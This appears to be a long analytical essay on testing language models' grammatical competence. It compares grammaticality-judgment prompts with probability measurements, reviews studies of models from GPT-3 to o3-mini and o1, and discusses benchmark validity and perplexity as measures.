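Companies rarely let outsiders examine the activations of their best models, so critics usually test these models by asking them whether a sentence is grammatical, what is wrong with it, or what its syntactic tree looks like. These tasks are metalinguistic, because they require talking about language instead of just using it.

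Linguists have built most of their theories on speakers' judgments, so it seems fair to ask models for the same evidence. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) argue that anyone who has learned a rule will both follow it and notice when others break it. An adult who says "I ate an apple" will also reject "I eated an apple". On this view, a model that writes the first sentence but accepts the second hasn't learned the rule.

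Judging whether a sentence is grammatical takes more than grammatical competence. A model may reliably write "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and still misinterpret the term "grammatically correct", or fail to apply its competence to a quoted sentence. Explaining a sentence also requires grammatical vocabulary, and diagramming it requires a particular theory and its notation. A wrong answer could come from a gap in any of these.

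### Eighty sentences, tested twice

Between November 2022 and February 2023, Dentella and colleagues tested ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3). They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, on eight topics such as agreement, adjective order and centre-embedding. For each sentence, they asked each model ten times, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" Only 57 percent of the 2,400 answers were right. Eighty English speakers, ten for each topic, judged the same sentences by pressing a key and did far better on the ungrammatical ones.

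The models said yes too often, and one can work out how often from the overall figures. Let h be the share of grammatical sentences that a model accepts, and f the share of ungrammatical ones. Since half the sentences are grammatical,

share of yes answers = (h + f) / 2

accuracy = (h + 1 − f) / 2

For davinci3, 89.1 percent of the answers were yes and 55.6 percent were right, which gives h = 0.95 and f = 0.84. The same calculation for all three models gives these percentages:

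| Model | Grammatical sentences accepted | Ungrammatical sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 69 | 51 |
| davinci3 | 95 | 84 |
| ChatGPT | 82 | 68 |

A model that ignored grammar would accept grammatical and ungrammatical sentences equally often. These models accepted grammatical sentences 11 to 18 percentage points more often, so their answers depended on grammar a little, but not enough to show competence.

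The models also changed their answers from one repetition to the next, while people became more consistent. Dentella and colleagues think this shows that the models weren't applying any rule, but random sampling could also explain it. At default settings, a model's choice of words is partly random, so if it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, it will output "no" about three times in ten without any change in the model itself. The inconsistency shows that the probabilities of the two answers were fairly close, which is unsurprising given how often the models were wrong.

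Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, retesting the same constructions in two ways. They first turned each sentence into a minimal pair and compared the probabilities of the two versions. The models scored at or near 100 percent on every construction except centre-embedding. The difference in surprisal within a pair also predicted how many people had accepted the sentence, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

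Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected that comparing two sentences is easier than judging one, but the other half of the retest used single sentences. Dentella and colleagues had let the models answer freely, while people had to press C for correct or N for not correct. Hu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions as the people. Davinci2 and davinci3 still performed close to chance, though davinci3 lost its bias towards yes. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were right more often than the people.

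So the two older models did fail as Dentella and colleagues reported, even though their probabilities distinguished nearly all the pairs. GPT-4 did not fail this way and scored higher than people, but its score needs careful interpretation because Hu and colleagues themselves doubt the answer key. The key counts "themselves" as wrong when used as a singular pronoun, although some speakers use it that way. It also counts "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as wrong, although that sentence belongs to a group that 43 percent of the participants called grammatical. GPT-4's higher score may mean that it knows English very well, or that it picked up a lot from usage guides.

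### Asking a model and measuring it

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares the two methods more systematically. One method is to measure the probability of "are" directly after "The keys to the cabinet". The other is to quote those words in a prompt, ask which word is most likely to come next, and measure the probability of "are" as the answer. The model has the same parameters in both cases, but the second method also tests whether the model can report its own predictions.

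They used three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. On 735 minimal pairs, they compared the probabilities each model gave the two sentences, then asked the models in several wordings whether each sentence was good English, or which of the two was better. Measuring the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. Models that did better than guessing were more accurate when the prompt included both sentences. In general, the less a question resembled next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the direct measurements.

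Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about a sentence can't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge, which seems right. They also suggest treating a model's probabilities as its competence and its answers as its performance. This is less convincing, because the probability of a sentence depends on what people want to say and how often they make mistakes, and Chomsky introduced competence to exclude such factors. Probabilities and answers both seem to measure performance, though answering a question adds difficulties unrelated to grammar.

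Developmental psychologists call such difficulties task demands. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that task demands would hurt weaker models more, as they hurt younger children more. They tested 13 base models with between one and 70 billion parameters, and measured the gap between the two methods in log odds:

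gap = ln(d / (1 − d)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

Here d is a model's accuracy when we compare the probabilities it assigns to the sentences, and q is its accuracy when we ask it which sentence is more grammatical. The gap is the log odds of d minus the log odds of q. In an invented example, a small model with d = 0.8 and q = 0.5 has a gap of 1.39, while a larger model with d = 0.9 and q = 0.8 has a gap of 0.81.

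The gap did shrink as models grew, though the evidence for grammar was fairly weak (p = 0.046). Models in two families, Pythia and OLMo, hardly did better than guessing when asked, whatever their size. But nobody had trained these base models to answer questions. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, the psychologist Gary Lupyan reports preliminary tests in which base models struggled to write ungrammatical sentences on request. Fine-tuning on a small set of general instructions, with no grammaticality judgments, seemed to be enough for models to separate grammar from meaning explicitly. If this holds up, the fine-tuning probably taught the models to report a distinction they had already learned, since the examples contained so little about grammar.

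The shrinking gap also makes it harder to blame a model's failures on task demands. That explanation is plausible for a model that barely follows instructions, but much less so for one that can write software. When a strong model gives a wrong answer about a simple sentence, we can't just assume that it misunderstood the question.

Another way around the problem is to ask what a sentence means. In Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023), *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, seven models read short texts such as "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", then had to say, for example, whether Mary deceived Lucy. This is a much better test of grammar, because anyone who understands the passive can answer without knowing what a passive is. As a group, the models did no better than chance. GPT-4 did best, with 83 percent, while 51 of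 the 400 people who took the test made no mistakes. But GPT-4 already scored well above the other models, and much stronger models have appeared since.

### Twenty-six prompts for o3-mini

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case against a stronger model in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*. They tested o3-mini-high, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025, set to its highest reasoning effort. They gave it 26 prompts, then ran each one three more times with similar results. The model had no trouble with the first seven, which included writing a palindrome and counting the r's in "strawberry", but it had trouble with most of the others. Murphy and colleagues conclude that such models haven't yet acquired even formal competence.

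This study is the source of the "glart" prompt. With the word's two invented meanings, "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" is a sentence:

```
glarts [glarts glart] glart glarts
aliens [that aliens please] please aliens
```

Murphy and colleagues added a sixth word, "glarts", and then two more, and the model still labeled the string grammatical both times.

Murphy and colleagues also prompted o3-mini to make deliberate mistakes. When asked for a complex ungrammatical sentence, it wrote a surreal but grammatical one. When asked to break any rule, it offered "Who did who see?", which they regard as ordinary English. They then asked for two sentences, with the error in the second depending on the grammar of the first. The model began with "The pair of scholars debate their thesis" and claimed that the verb should have been "debates". After they pointed out its mistakes, it did produce ungrammatical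 sentences, but in four attempts it never linked the errors in the required way.

Some of the grading is debatable. Since the 1970s, generative linguists have usually treated questions like "What did who see?" as ungrammatical, because one question word has moved to the front of the sentence past another that was closer to the front. "Who did who see?" has the same problem, so o3-mini's answer was close to the textbook one.

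The result was similar when o3-mini judged 16 sentences. It correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones but also rejected three of the five grammatical ones, so it erred towards rejecting sentences, whereas the models of 2023 had erred towards accepting them. One of the grammatical sentences it rejected was "John likes Mary's picture of himself", because John was "too far removed" from "himself". Many speakers accept this sentence, although Chomsky's binding theory of the 1980s, as textbooks usually present it, rules it out for much the same reason. Another was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense only if Saul is a prize, such as a pet or a painting.

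Murphy and colleagues also had o3-mini sort 24 sentences into four levels of acceptability. Linguists had described ten of these as partly acceptable, and o3-mini agreed on only one. They counted two others as correct because it rejected them with reasonable explanations. It accepted "The salmon was fast and delicious", which is odd because the live fish was fast and the cooked one was delicious. Plenty of English speakers might accept it too. Murphy and colleagues took the ratings from the linguistics literature and didn't ask ordinary speakers to sort the same sentences.

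Almost anyone would fail a few of the prompts. In one, the model had to produce a paradox more sophisticated than any that exists, which Murphy and colleagues admit may be unfair. In another, it had to write ten sentences that each break two rules in a way that makes the result acceptable. In a third, it had to write three linked sentences, one of them visibly ungrammatical, with nonsense words in place of words like "the" and "with". It put two nonsense words side by side to stand for "a the", but a reader could just as well take them to mean "with the".

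Murphy and colleagues call their study preliminary and its sample small. They also acknowledge that the software that draws the trees may have caused the faulty ones. Their most important caveat is that they have no human scores to compare with o3-mini's. This matters because people often make the same mistakes as o3-mini on two kinds of sentence in the test.

### Sentences that also fool people

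"The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John" lacks a verb. Compare it with a complete sentence of the same type:

```
the patient [the nurse [the clinic had hired] admitted] met Jack
the doctor [the nurse [the hospital had hired] ???] met John
```

In one sentence, the patient met Jack, the nurse admitted the patient, and the clinic had hired the nurse. In the other, "the nurse" has no verb. o3-mini missed this problem when asked whether the sentence was acceptable. When asked for a syntax tree in the style of Chomsky's Minimalist Program, it added a second "met." The request was a little misleading, since it implied that the sentence had a tree.

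In their comprehension study, Dentella and colleagues concede that people may not notice the missing verb either. The judgments from 2023 support this. Hu and colleagues report that people judged only 47.1 percent of the centre-embedded sentences correctly. By the accuracy formula above, h − f is about −0.06, so people accepted the ungrammatical sentences roughly six percentage points *more* often than the grammatical ones. That is a small difference among ten people, but they clearly weren't telling the two kinds apart.

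Dentella and colleagues reply that people, unlike models, get such sentences right when they reflect. The participants in the 2023 study can't have reflected much, because the typical session took just over nine minutes for 110 sentences, or about five seconds each. With more time, most readers could presumably match three nouns to two verbs and find one verb missing. o3-mini-high made its mistake even though it had been set to reason at length, so it is fair to criticize the model as a checker of sentences. But the mistake is poor evidence that the model lacks a grammar of relative clauses, because people make it too at normal speed and are not thought to lack that grammar.

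Katzir argues that models differ from people because models have no trouble with centre-embedding. If a model has trouble with the same defective sentences that people accept, it resembles people in at least this respect, which does not fit well with that argument.

"More women have finished university than he has" is a different kind of illusion. Such sentences often sound acceptable at first, but "more women" has to be compared with another number of people, and "he" is only one person. Linguists, including Murphy and colleagues, call this a comparative illusion. It may not be equally strong in every example. "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have" could pass for a clumsy remark about how often people have been there, but the university sentence is harder to read that way because hardly anyone finishes university repeatedly. Without human ratings of the same sentences, we can't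 tell whether o3-mini was easier to fool than people are.

In these prompts, Murphy and colleagues also asked whether the sentences were "acceptable". A sentence can break a rule and still be acceptable in Chomsky's sense, so "yes" may be the right answer. They describe the fault in the comparatives as one of meaning, but they criticize o3-mini for noting only that the structure was acceptable. Elsewhere they criticize it for failing to separate structure from meaning.

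### When a model draws the right tree

Other tests of explicit analysis have gone much better. Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023), in *Large linguistic models*, study whether models can do "the work that linguists do". The 2025 version of their paper compares o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. For each task they wrote 30 new problems, so that the models couldn't have memorized the answers. The syntactic tasks asked for computer code that draws trees according to X-bar theory, a generative account of phrases. Three graduate students in linguistics marked each answer as right or wrong, and the majority decided. These are the percentages of correct answers:

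| Task | o1 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Tree showing how a phrase has moved | 93 | 20 to 27 |
| Tree for a phrase within a phrase of the same type | 87 | about 36 |
| Two trees for an ambiguous sentence | 63 | 33 or less |
| Where a sound rule applies in an invented language | 63 | below 14 |

One of the ambiguous sentences, "Eliza wanted her cast out", can mean either that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or that she wanted someone expelled, and o1 drew an appropriate tree for each meaning. It also correctly added another clause to the middle of a centre-embedded sentence about the worldview that Nietzsche's prose expressed. In the extended sentence, a philosopher whom Nietzsche admired wrote the prose.

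The students marked somewhat leniently, ignoring mistakes unrelated to the skill being tested. Even so, these results show that o3-mini's bad trees don't reflect a general limit on language models. Beguš and colleagues suspect that o1 does better because it writes out intermediate steps. They use this to argue against Katzir's claim that extra time is useless to a model, though o1 was also trained differently from the other models.

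It is less clear that o1's trees tell us about the grammar it uses when it writes. Beguš and colleagues say that people need linguistic competence before they can analyse language, and they hope that prompting a model for trees may reveal the structure behind its ordinary output. One reason for doubt is that o1 worked out where a sound rule applied in 19 of 30 invented languages, each consisting of 40 words. It had never encountered these languages, and it analysed them as a linguist analyses an unfamiliar language, by applying general methods to the data. It could diagram English sentences in the same way, using methods from the textbooks in its training data. Using new test sentences prevents a model from reciting a memorized tree, but not from applying a method it has read about.

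Its tree for "When do you think she will arrive?", for example, shows "when" stopping at the edge of the lower clause on its way to the front, as many generative theories require. Such a stopping place makes long-distance questions easier for people to process, but the experiments on these questions, which used other models, found no sign that it does the same for models. So a model might draw the stop correctly even if nothing in how it reads or writes questions corresponds to it.

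### The child who can't draw a tree

Lupyan calls it absurd to fault a model for failing to draw a Minimalist tree, because his five-year-old is a highly competent speaker who can't draw one either, or explain why a sentence is ungrammatical. This is a decisive objection to treating trees and explanations as requirements for competence. But it doesn't cover everything in the test, because, as Murphy and colleagues point out, an adult with no training can produce an ungrammatical sentence by listing random words.

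Lupyan also reports an informal experiment in which GPT-5 wrote sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible. People rated them about as meaningless as sentences written by other people, and couldn't reliably tell which were which. The experiment shows that GPT-5 could keep grammar while dropping meaning. But o3-mini had already done that by accident, when it had difficulty breaking the grammar on purpose and wrote surreal sentences instead of ungrammatical ones.

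Futrell and Mahowald praised the answers that ChatGPT and Claude gave to the "glart" prompt in 2026, but they admit that they weren't sure how to answer it themselves, because the prompt doesn't make clear whether "glart" takes an object. The string they print is one word shorter than the one in the original prompt, so the two tests may differ slightly. Success on one prompt is weak evidence that newer models would pass the other 25, and o3-mini's mistakes are equally weak evidence that they would fail.

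Futrell and Mahowald also suggest that a model might answer explicit questions about grammar with an entirely different system from the one it uses to write. "John likes Mary's picture of himself" would be a useful test, because the textbook rule forbids it but many speakers accept it. A model that has learned the rule could reject the sentence when asked and still give it a much higher probability than "John likes Mary's picture of themselves".

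People can be inconsistent in the same way. A pupil may learn that one shouldn't end a sentence with a preposition, answer every exam question accordingly, and still ask friends, "Who are you going out with?" A pupil who fails the exam may speak the same English as the one who passes.

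## When does a test drawn from a linguistic theory mislead?

An exam on where to put prepositions may measure quite accurately what a pupil remembers from class. It misleads only when someone treats the mark as a measure of the pupil's English. It is easy to make the same mistake with tests of language models, because we cannot observe competence directly and have to infer it from whatever the test measures.

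Psychologists have the same problem with personality and intelligence, which they call constructs. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models. Most of the articles presenting these benchmarks defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, and only 53 percent of the articles gave evidence that the test measured it. The definition of linguistic competence is also contested.

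*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that go back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Different tests of one construct should give similar results, and their scores shouldn't just reflect some other ability. Tests of grammar have a mixed record on both. Davinci3 did very well when researchers compared probabilities and very badly when they asked it questions, so at least one method was a poor measure of its grammar. A score that depends on plausibility partly measures general knowledge. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences widened as the embedding became more complex, to a median of more than 25 points. A test with only plausible sentences would have overstated how much the models relied on syntax.

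### How a theory gets into a test

Theory can affect a test in four ways.

- It guides the choice of sentences. Generative linguists like to test centre-embedding, because they hold that the grammar allows any amount of it. A usage-based linguist might choose idioms and half-fixed phrases, and a model could do well on one set and badly on the other.
- It can determine the answer key. Someone who marks "John likes Mary's picture of himself" as wrong is relying on a textbook version of binding theory, since many speakers accept the sentence.
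- It links knowledge to responses. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) takes Katzir's view that models show no meaningful distinction between competence and performance. If so, the same mistake counts against a model's knowledge but not necessarily against a person's.
- It sets the standard of comparison. In one test of agreement that *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* describes, GPT-2 preferred the right verb in all the sentences with plural subjects but only 79 percent of those with singular ones. Next to a rule without exceptions, 79 percent looks poor. But people produced the right verb only 85 percent of the time in such sentences.

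### Three questions about one sentence

Some uses of theory do much more harm than others. Take "John promised Mary to leave". One can ask who leaves, whether "to leave" has a silent subject, or whether the tree contains a trace, an invisible element that a phrase leaves behind when it moves. Four theories give these answers:

| Theory | Who leaves? | Silent subject? | Trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomsky's theory of 1965 | John | a second "John", which a transformation deletes | no |
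| Government and binding | John | a silent pronoun | no |
| Norbert Hornstein's theory of control (1999) | John | the trace of "John" | yes |
| Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar | John | none | no |

In Hornstein's theory, "John" starts as the subject of "leave" and moves up to become the subject of "promised", leaving a trace behind. English speakers can tell who leaves without knowing any linguistics, and every theory has to get that right. But speakers have no intuitions about traces, and even linguists in Chomsky's tradition disagree about whether this sentence contains one.

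Suppose a model names the right person in all of 100 sentences of this kind and draws every tree with a silent pronoun. A grader who believes in government and binding would give the trees full marks, and a follower of Hornstein would give them zero, although the model's English is the same in both cases. A model could also reproduce the approved tree from a textbook and still name the wrong person.

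A test for deep structure in the 1965 sense would mislead even more. Chomsky later dropped that level from his theory, and if his current theory is right, every human speaker would fail the test.

A disputed structure can still be a good hypothesis about a model, even if it is a bad test of the model's linguistic competence. Kennedy used one such structure, an extra layer in clauses after "want", to predict a difference in models' activations. If her prediction had failed completely, we would have learned something about the models or the theory, but we couldn't have concluded that the models knew no English.

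Researchers can also test a model on who leaves without asking it about the sentence. After "Mary promised John to behave", the next word should be "herself" rather than "himself", because Mary is the one who has to behave. Millière describes a 2022 study by Lee and Schuster that used reflexive pronouns in this way. GPT-2 performed almost perfectly on object control, but at chance on subject control when another noun came between the pronoun and the subject. Its performance on subject control is a failure under any of the four theories.

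### What a test without theory would miss

Borchmann complains that critics judge language models by criteria from "specific—and contestable—theories". About traces he has a point. But a tester who avoided linguistic theory altogether, and just took control sentences at random from ordinary text, would get a very misleading result. Object control was far more common than subject control in the web text that Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme searched. If a model always chose the object, its expected score on a random sample of their sentences would be

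10,435 / (10,435 + 209) = 98 percent

although it would be wrong about every "promise" sentence. The remedy is to test equal numbers of each type, but one has to know from linguistics that there are two types.

This supports Futrell and Mahowald's view that anyone who studies language in models needs linguistic constructs. Even the simple test with "the keys to the cabinet" relies on the notion of a subject. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) reports a related warning from Kenneth Church and others that pursuing higher benchmark scores can push linguistic theory aside and leave researchers unable to explain why models succeed.

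A test can use a construct from linguistics without depending on one theory of it. Here is an example:

```
Which letter did you burn without opening?       good
Which letter did you burn without opening it?    good
Which letter did you burn it without opening?    bad
```

"Opening" normally needs an object, but it can lack one here because "burn" also has a gap after it. Linguists call the gap after "opening" a parasitic gap. They disagree about how it arises, and some derive certain parasitic gaps in much the same way as the paired gaps in "the book that Mary bought and John read". Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, argues that contrasts like these remain stable across theories, even though their names come from particular theories. That seems right, because a linguist who doesn't believe in gaps still has to explain why the last sentence is bad.

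Johnsen asked GPT-4 and a large Llama 3 model to rate 80 sets of English and Norwegian sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4 scored 100 percent on English parasitic gaps. It scored 83 percent on paired gaps in English and 29 percent on those in Norwegian. However, Johnsen marks the parasitic gap sentence "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" as ungrammatical in the list of test sentences, but correctly treats sentences of this type as well formed when discussing the results. If Johnsen scored the answers by the list, GPT-4 had to reject well-formed English sentences to get a perfect score. The 100 percent is therefore hard to interpret, although the contrast is a good one to test.

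### Rules that speakers don't follow

Some answer keys are wrong because they apply a rule more strictly than speakers do. In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) argue that this problem is widespread. CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences from linguistics textbooks, labels each sentence acceptable or unacceptable. When Tom Juzek asked people to judge some of these sentences, their judgments were matters of degree.

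Another of their examples concerns inference. Some researchers tested models on a rule like this one, which is meant to hold whatever words replace the letters:

if X is more Y than Z, then Z is less Y than X

The rule that "X is more A than Y" implies "Y is less A than X" works for "Anne is more cheerful than Bob". But nobody concludes from "Anne is more cheerful than careful" that careful is less cheerful than Anne. A model that applied the rule without exception would be worse at English than one that didn't.

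Weissweiler and colleagues are less convincing about COGS, a 2020 test in which models had to translate sentences into logical formulas. Its designers expected a model that had learned from sentences like "Jane gave the cake to John" to handle "Jane gave John the cake", and the models did poorly. Weissweiler and colleagues point out that speakers don't switch freely between these patterns, since a rule allowing this would also produce "Explain him the problem". They are right about what people say, but anyone who knows English can *understand* "Jane gave John the cake", so a model that can't interpret it does lack something. As Millière notes, many transformers have since done well on tests of this kind, often with changes to their design or training.

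A model breaks a rule in a humanlike way only if people break it in the same cases. Without this condition, someone could excuse any mistake by arguing that language has no strict rules.

Weissweiler and colleagues would rather test the constructions of construction grammar, from single words to sentence patterns. This is a theory too, and a test based on it needs the same scrutiny. It doesn't make the tests any easier, though. Compare:

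- It was so heavy that it fell.
- She was so happy that she won.
- He was so certain that it rained.

In "It was so heavy that it fell," the weight caused the fall. But in "She was so happy that she won," the happiness didn't cause the win, and in "He was so certain that it rained," the certainty didn't cause the rain. Weissweiler and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models failed to distinguish what such sentences imply. This is a fair test because English speakers can confirm these differences whether or not they accept construction grammar.

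Testers often don't check their answer keys against people's answers. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social support. On average, people's answers matched the official ones 69.7 percent of the time, but on social support they matched only 45 percent, which is worse than guessing. None of the nine benchmarks tested grammar, but the disputed sentences in Dentella's test suggest that grammar tests have this problem too.

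Ying and colleagues recommend using people's responses as the answer key, including their disagreements. For grammar, the time people have to think also matters. Readers in a hurry often accept a centre-embedded sentence with a missing verb, so a key based only on quick judgments would count that sentence as grammatical. A test of competence needs judgments that people have had time to reconsider. Quick judgments are useful for testing whether a model makes mistakes like ours.

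### Giving people and models the same chance

Babies seem to know that unsupported things should fall, even though they drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. They stare longer at an object that floats in the air than at one that rests on something. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should make similar allowances for machines. They can give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or adapt the task to each.

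One of his examples comes from image recognition. Some networks confidently labelled a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls as a crossword puzzle, which no person would do. But the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from a few of the same labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance.

Fair comparisons can also confirm a difference. Because chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some signs but never the syntax, so we can be more confident that chimpanzees lack something besides the right vocal tract.

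Andrew Lampinen applied this kind of reasoning to nested sentences in 2023. As Millière recounts, Lakretz and colleagues had found that GPT-2 XL was nearly perfect on short nested clauses but fell below chance when they added three words, such as "near the cabinet" in this example:

```
the keys [that the man near the cabinet holds] are ...
```

They concluded that transformers are fundamentally limited in handling such sentences. But the people in their earlier experiment had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the models saw only the test sentences. Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a model from DeepMind, several example sentences before each test, and it did better than the people even on the hardest sentences. He also reanalysed the human results and found that people were near chance the first few times they saw the difficult structures, even after their training.

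Chinchilla was much larger than GPT-2 XL, but size alone probably doesn't explain its success, because GPT-3 was larger still and had failed without examples. The examples seem more likely to have helped Chinchilla use what it had already learned than to have taught it the construction, because a few sentences are very little to learn a grammar from, and the people had practised too. If so, a model, like a person, can know a construction and still fail a test of it because of the test's conditions.

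*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do. Lakretz and colleagues tested people and still overestimated how well an unpractised person does. This mistake is even easier to make without any human scores, as in Murphy and colleagues' test of o3-mini.

### What a fair test needs

A test based on a linguistic theory can be good evidence about a model's competence if it meets these conditions:

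1. Rival theories agree on the right answers. If they don't, the tester should report the score as agreement with one theory.
2. Native speakers have judged the actual sentences, with time to reconsider, and the scoring allows for sentences on which they disagree.
3. Known shortcuts fail. The tester can work out in advance what a model would score by always choosing the nearest noun, then select sentences on which that does no better than guessing.
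4. People and models get equivalent instructions, examples and practice.
5. Someone examines the errors. Bean and colleagues recommend checking whether mistakes come from the ability under test or from something else, such as the format of the answers.

BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs, meets some of these conditions. Most of its contrasts don't depend on one theory, and it includes human judgments. Individual people agreed with its answers 88.6 percent of the time, so GPT-2's score of 81.5 percent was closer to human performance than it looks. But *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* notes that a simple n-gram model also does fairly well on parts of BLiMP. A high score on those parts is weak evidence that a model has learned grammar, even if the linguistics behind them is sound.

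## Can a model be judged by how well it predicts text instead?

Even in a well-designed grammar test, someone has to choose the sentences, and the choice usually depends on linguistics. Borchmann would rather start from text. He counts a claim as linguistic only if corpus statistics or experiments could falsify its predictions about distributions over texts or observable properties of utterances. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, so it makes a vast number of such predictions, and anyone with enough text can score them. Borchmann doesn't object to comparing models with human minds, but he wants models to be evaluated on these predictions first.

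Borchmann's condition is less restrictive than it may seem. Chomsky's analysis of "John decided on the boat" meets it because the analysis implies that nobody will take "The boat was decided on by John" to mean that John was aboard, which an experimenter can check by asking people. Borchmann says claims about politeness also qualify when they predict which forms people choose in which contexts.

The condition excludes disputes between theories that predict the same texts and judgments, such as whether "John promised Mary to leave" contains a trace or a silent pronoun. Borchmann accepts that claims that fail it may be valuable in psychology, but he doesn't count them as linguistics. Anyone who uses "competence" to mean something in a speaker's head will feel that he has changed the subject. Still, a good measure of how well a model captures the language people use would be useful, whatever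 we call it.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

The standard measure is cross-entropy, the average surprisal per token on text that the model didn't see in training. For a text of T tokens,

H = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

perplexity = 2ᴴ

Here is a four-token text with invented probabilities:

| Token | the | nurse | will | call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
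| Surprisal in bits | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The total is 8 bits, so the cross-entropy is 2 bits per token and the perplexity is 4.

A token's surprisal is the length of its best code, so a model with a lower cross-entropy can compress a text into a smaller file. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that practical coding methods can encode a long text to within a couple of bits of the ideal length.

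Scores per token are only comparable between models that split text in the same way. Suppose two models both need 40 bits for a sentence of 40 bytes (in English, a byte is usually one letter, space or punctuation mark). One model splits the sentence into eight tokens and the other into ten:

| | Tokens | Bits per token | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 5 | 32 | 1 |
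| Model B | 10 | 4 | 16 | 1 |

Model B's perplexity is half of Model A's, although the two predict the sentence equally well. Dividing the total log loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes the difference. Scores per byte still aren't comparable between languages, because a Chinese character usually takes three bytes and carries much more information than an English letter.

Even in bits per byte, a single score is hard to interpret. Cross-entropy has two parts:

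cross-entropy = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text

Even a perfect predictor can't score below the entropy, so only the divergence comes from the model's errors. Nobody knows the exact entropy of English, so a score of 1 bit per byte doesn't show how close a model is to perfect. But the entropy is the same for every model tested on the same text, so differences between their scores are meaningful.

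### What the average hides

A construction can be important for grammar and still have almost no effect on this score. Suppose that it occurs once in 100,000 tokens, and that each time a model gives the right word half the probability it should, which costs one bit:

1 bit / 100,000 tokens = 0.00001 bits per token

If the model gives the right word a thousandth of the proper probability, which is a severe error, its loss on that word is about 10 bits higher each time, but its average loss rises by only 0.0001 bits.

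This frequency is realistic. The search of a million web sentences for control verbs found 209 with subject control, the "promise" type. At about 20 tokens per sentence, that is roughly one in 100,000 tokens. Most of these sentences probably contain no later word that depends on who promised to do what, so the real effect on the score would be even smaller.

For comparison, the cross-entropy of OpenAI's base models on fixed test data fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the research organization METR. At that rate, a few hours of progress would make up for a one-bit penalty on every subject-control sentence.

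Detecting the loss would also take an enormous amount of text. Suppose two models' surprisals for the same token typically differ by about one bit in either direction. The standard error of the average difference over n tokens is then about 1/√n bits, which shrinks to 0.00001 bits only when n reaches 10 billion. If a tester instead scores only the critical word in each of 100 sentences with the construction, the standard error is 0.1 bits and a loss of one bit is obvious.

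An early experiment shows how an average can hide a failure. As Millière recounts, Linzen and colleagues tested a recurrent network in 2016 on subject-verb agreement in sentences from Wikipedia. The network's overall error rate was only 6.78 percent, but it did much worse than chance when four misleading nouns came between the subject and the verb. Such sentences are rare in Wikipedia, so they hardly affected the average.

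The average also mixes grammar with everything else that helps to predict words. Imagine two models that read "The keys to the cabinet are in Ljubljana" and differ on only two words:

| | "are" | "Ljubljana" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 bit | 10 bits | 11 bits |
| Model B | 4 bits | 7 bits | 11 bits |

Two models can predict unseen text equally well and still differ in their grammar. One might be better at grammatical agreement, while the other gets the same score because it was trained on more text about Slovenia. Chomsky warned in 1965 that conflicting theories can often cover the same data, and the same problem arises here. Testing on unseen text answers part of his objection, because a model that had merely memorized its training text would do badly.

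Cross-entropy can still be a useful guide to grammar. In a 2018 study that Millière also describes, the recurrent networks that predicted text best were also the best at agreement. This is to be expected, since a network that gets better at predicting text in general will usually get better at predicting verbs. We therefore have reason to expect good grammar from a model with a low cross-entropy, but we can't tell from its cross-entropy which constructions it gets wrong.

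The remedy is to score fewer tokens. *Perplexity*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes one method that averages over every token in a text and another that counts only the target tokens at the end, given the words before them. With the second method, a one-bit loss on "are" counts as a full bit. But someone has to choose the targets, so the method still needs the linguist whom Borchmann's approach seemed to make unnecessary.

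### Which texts are the language?

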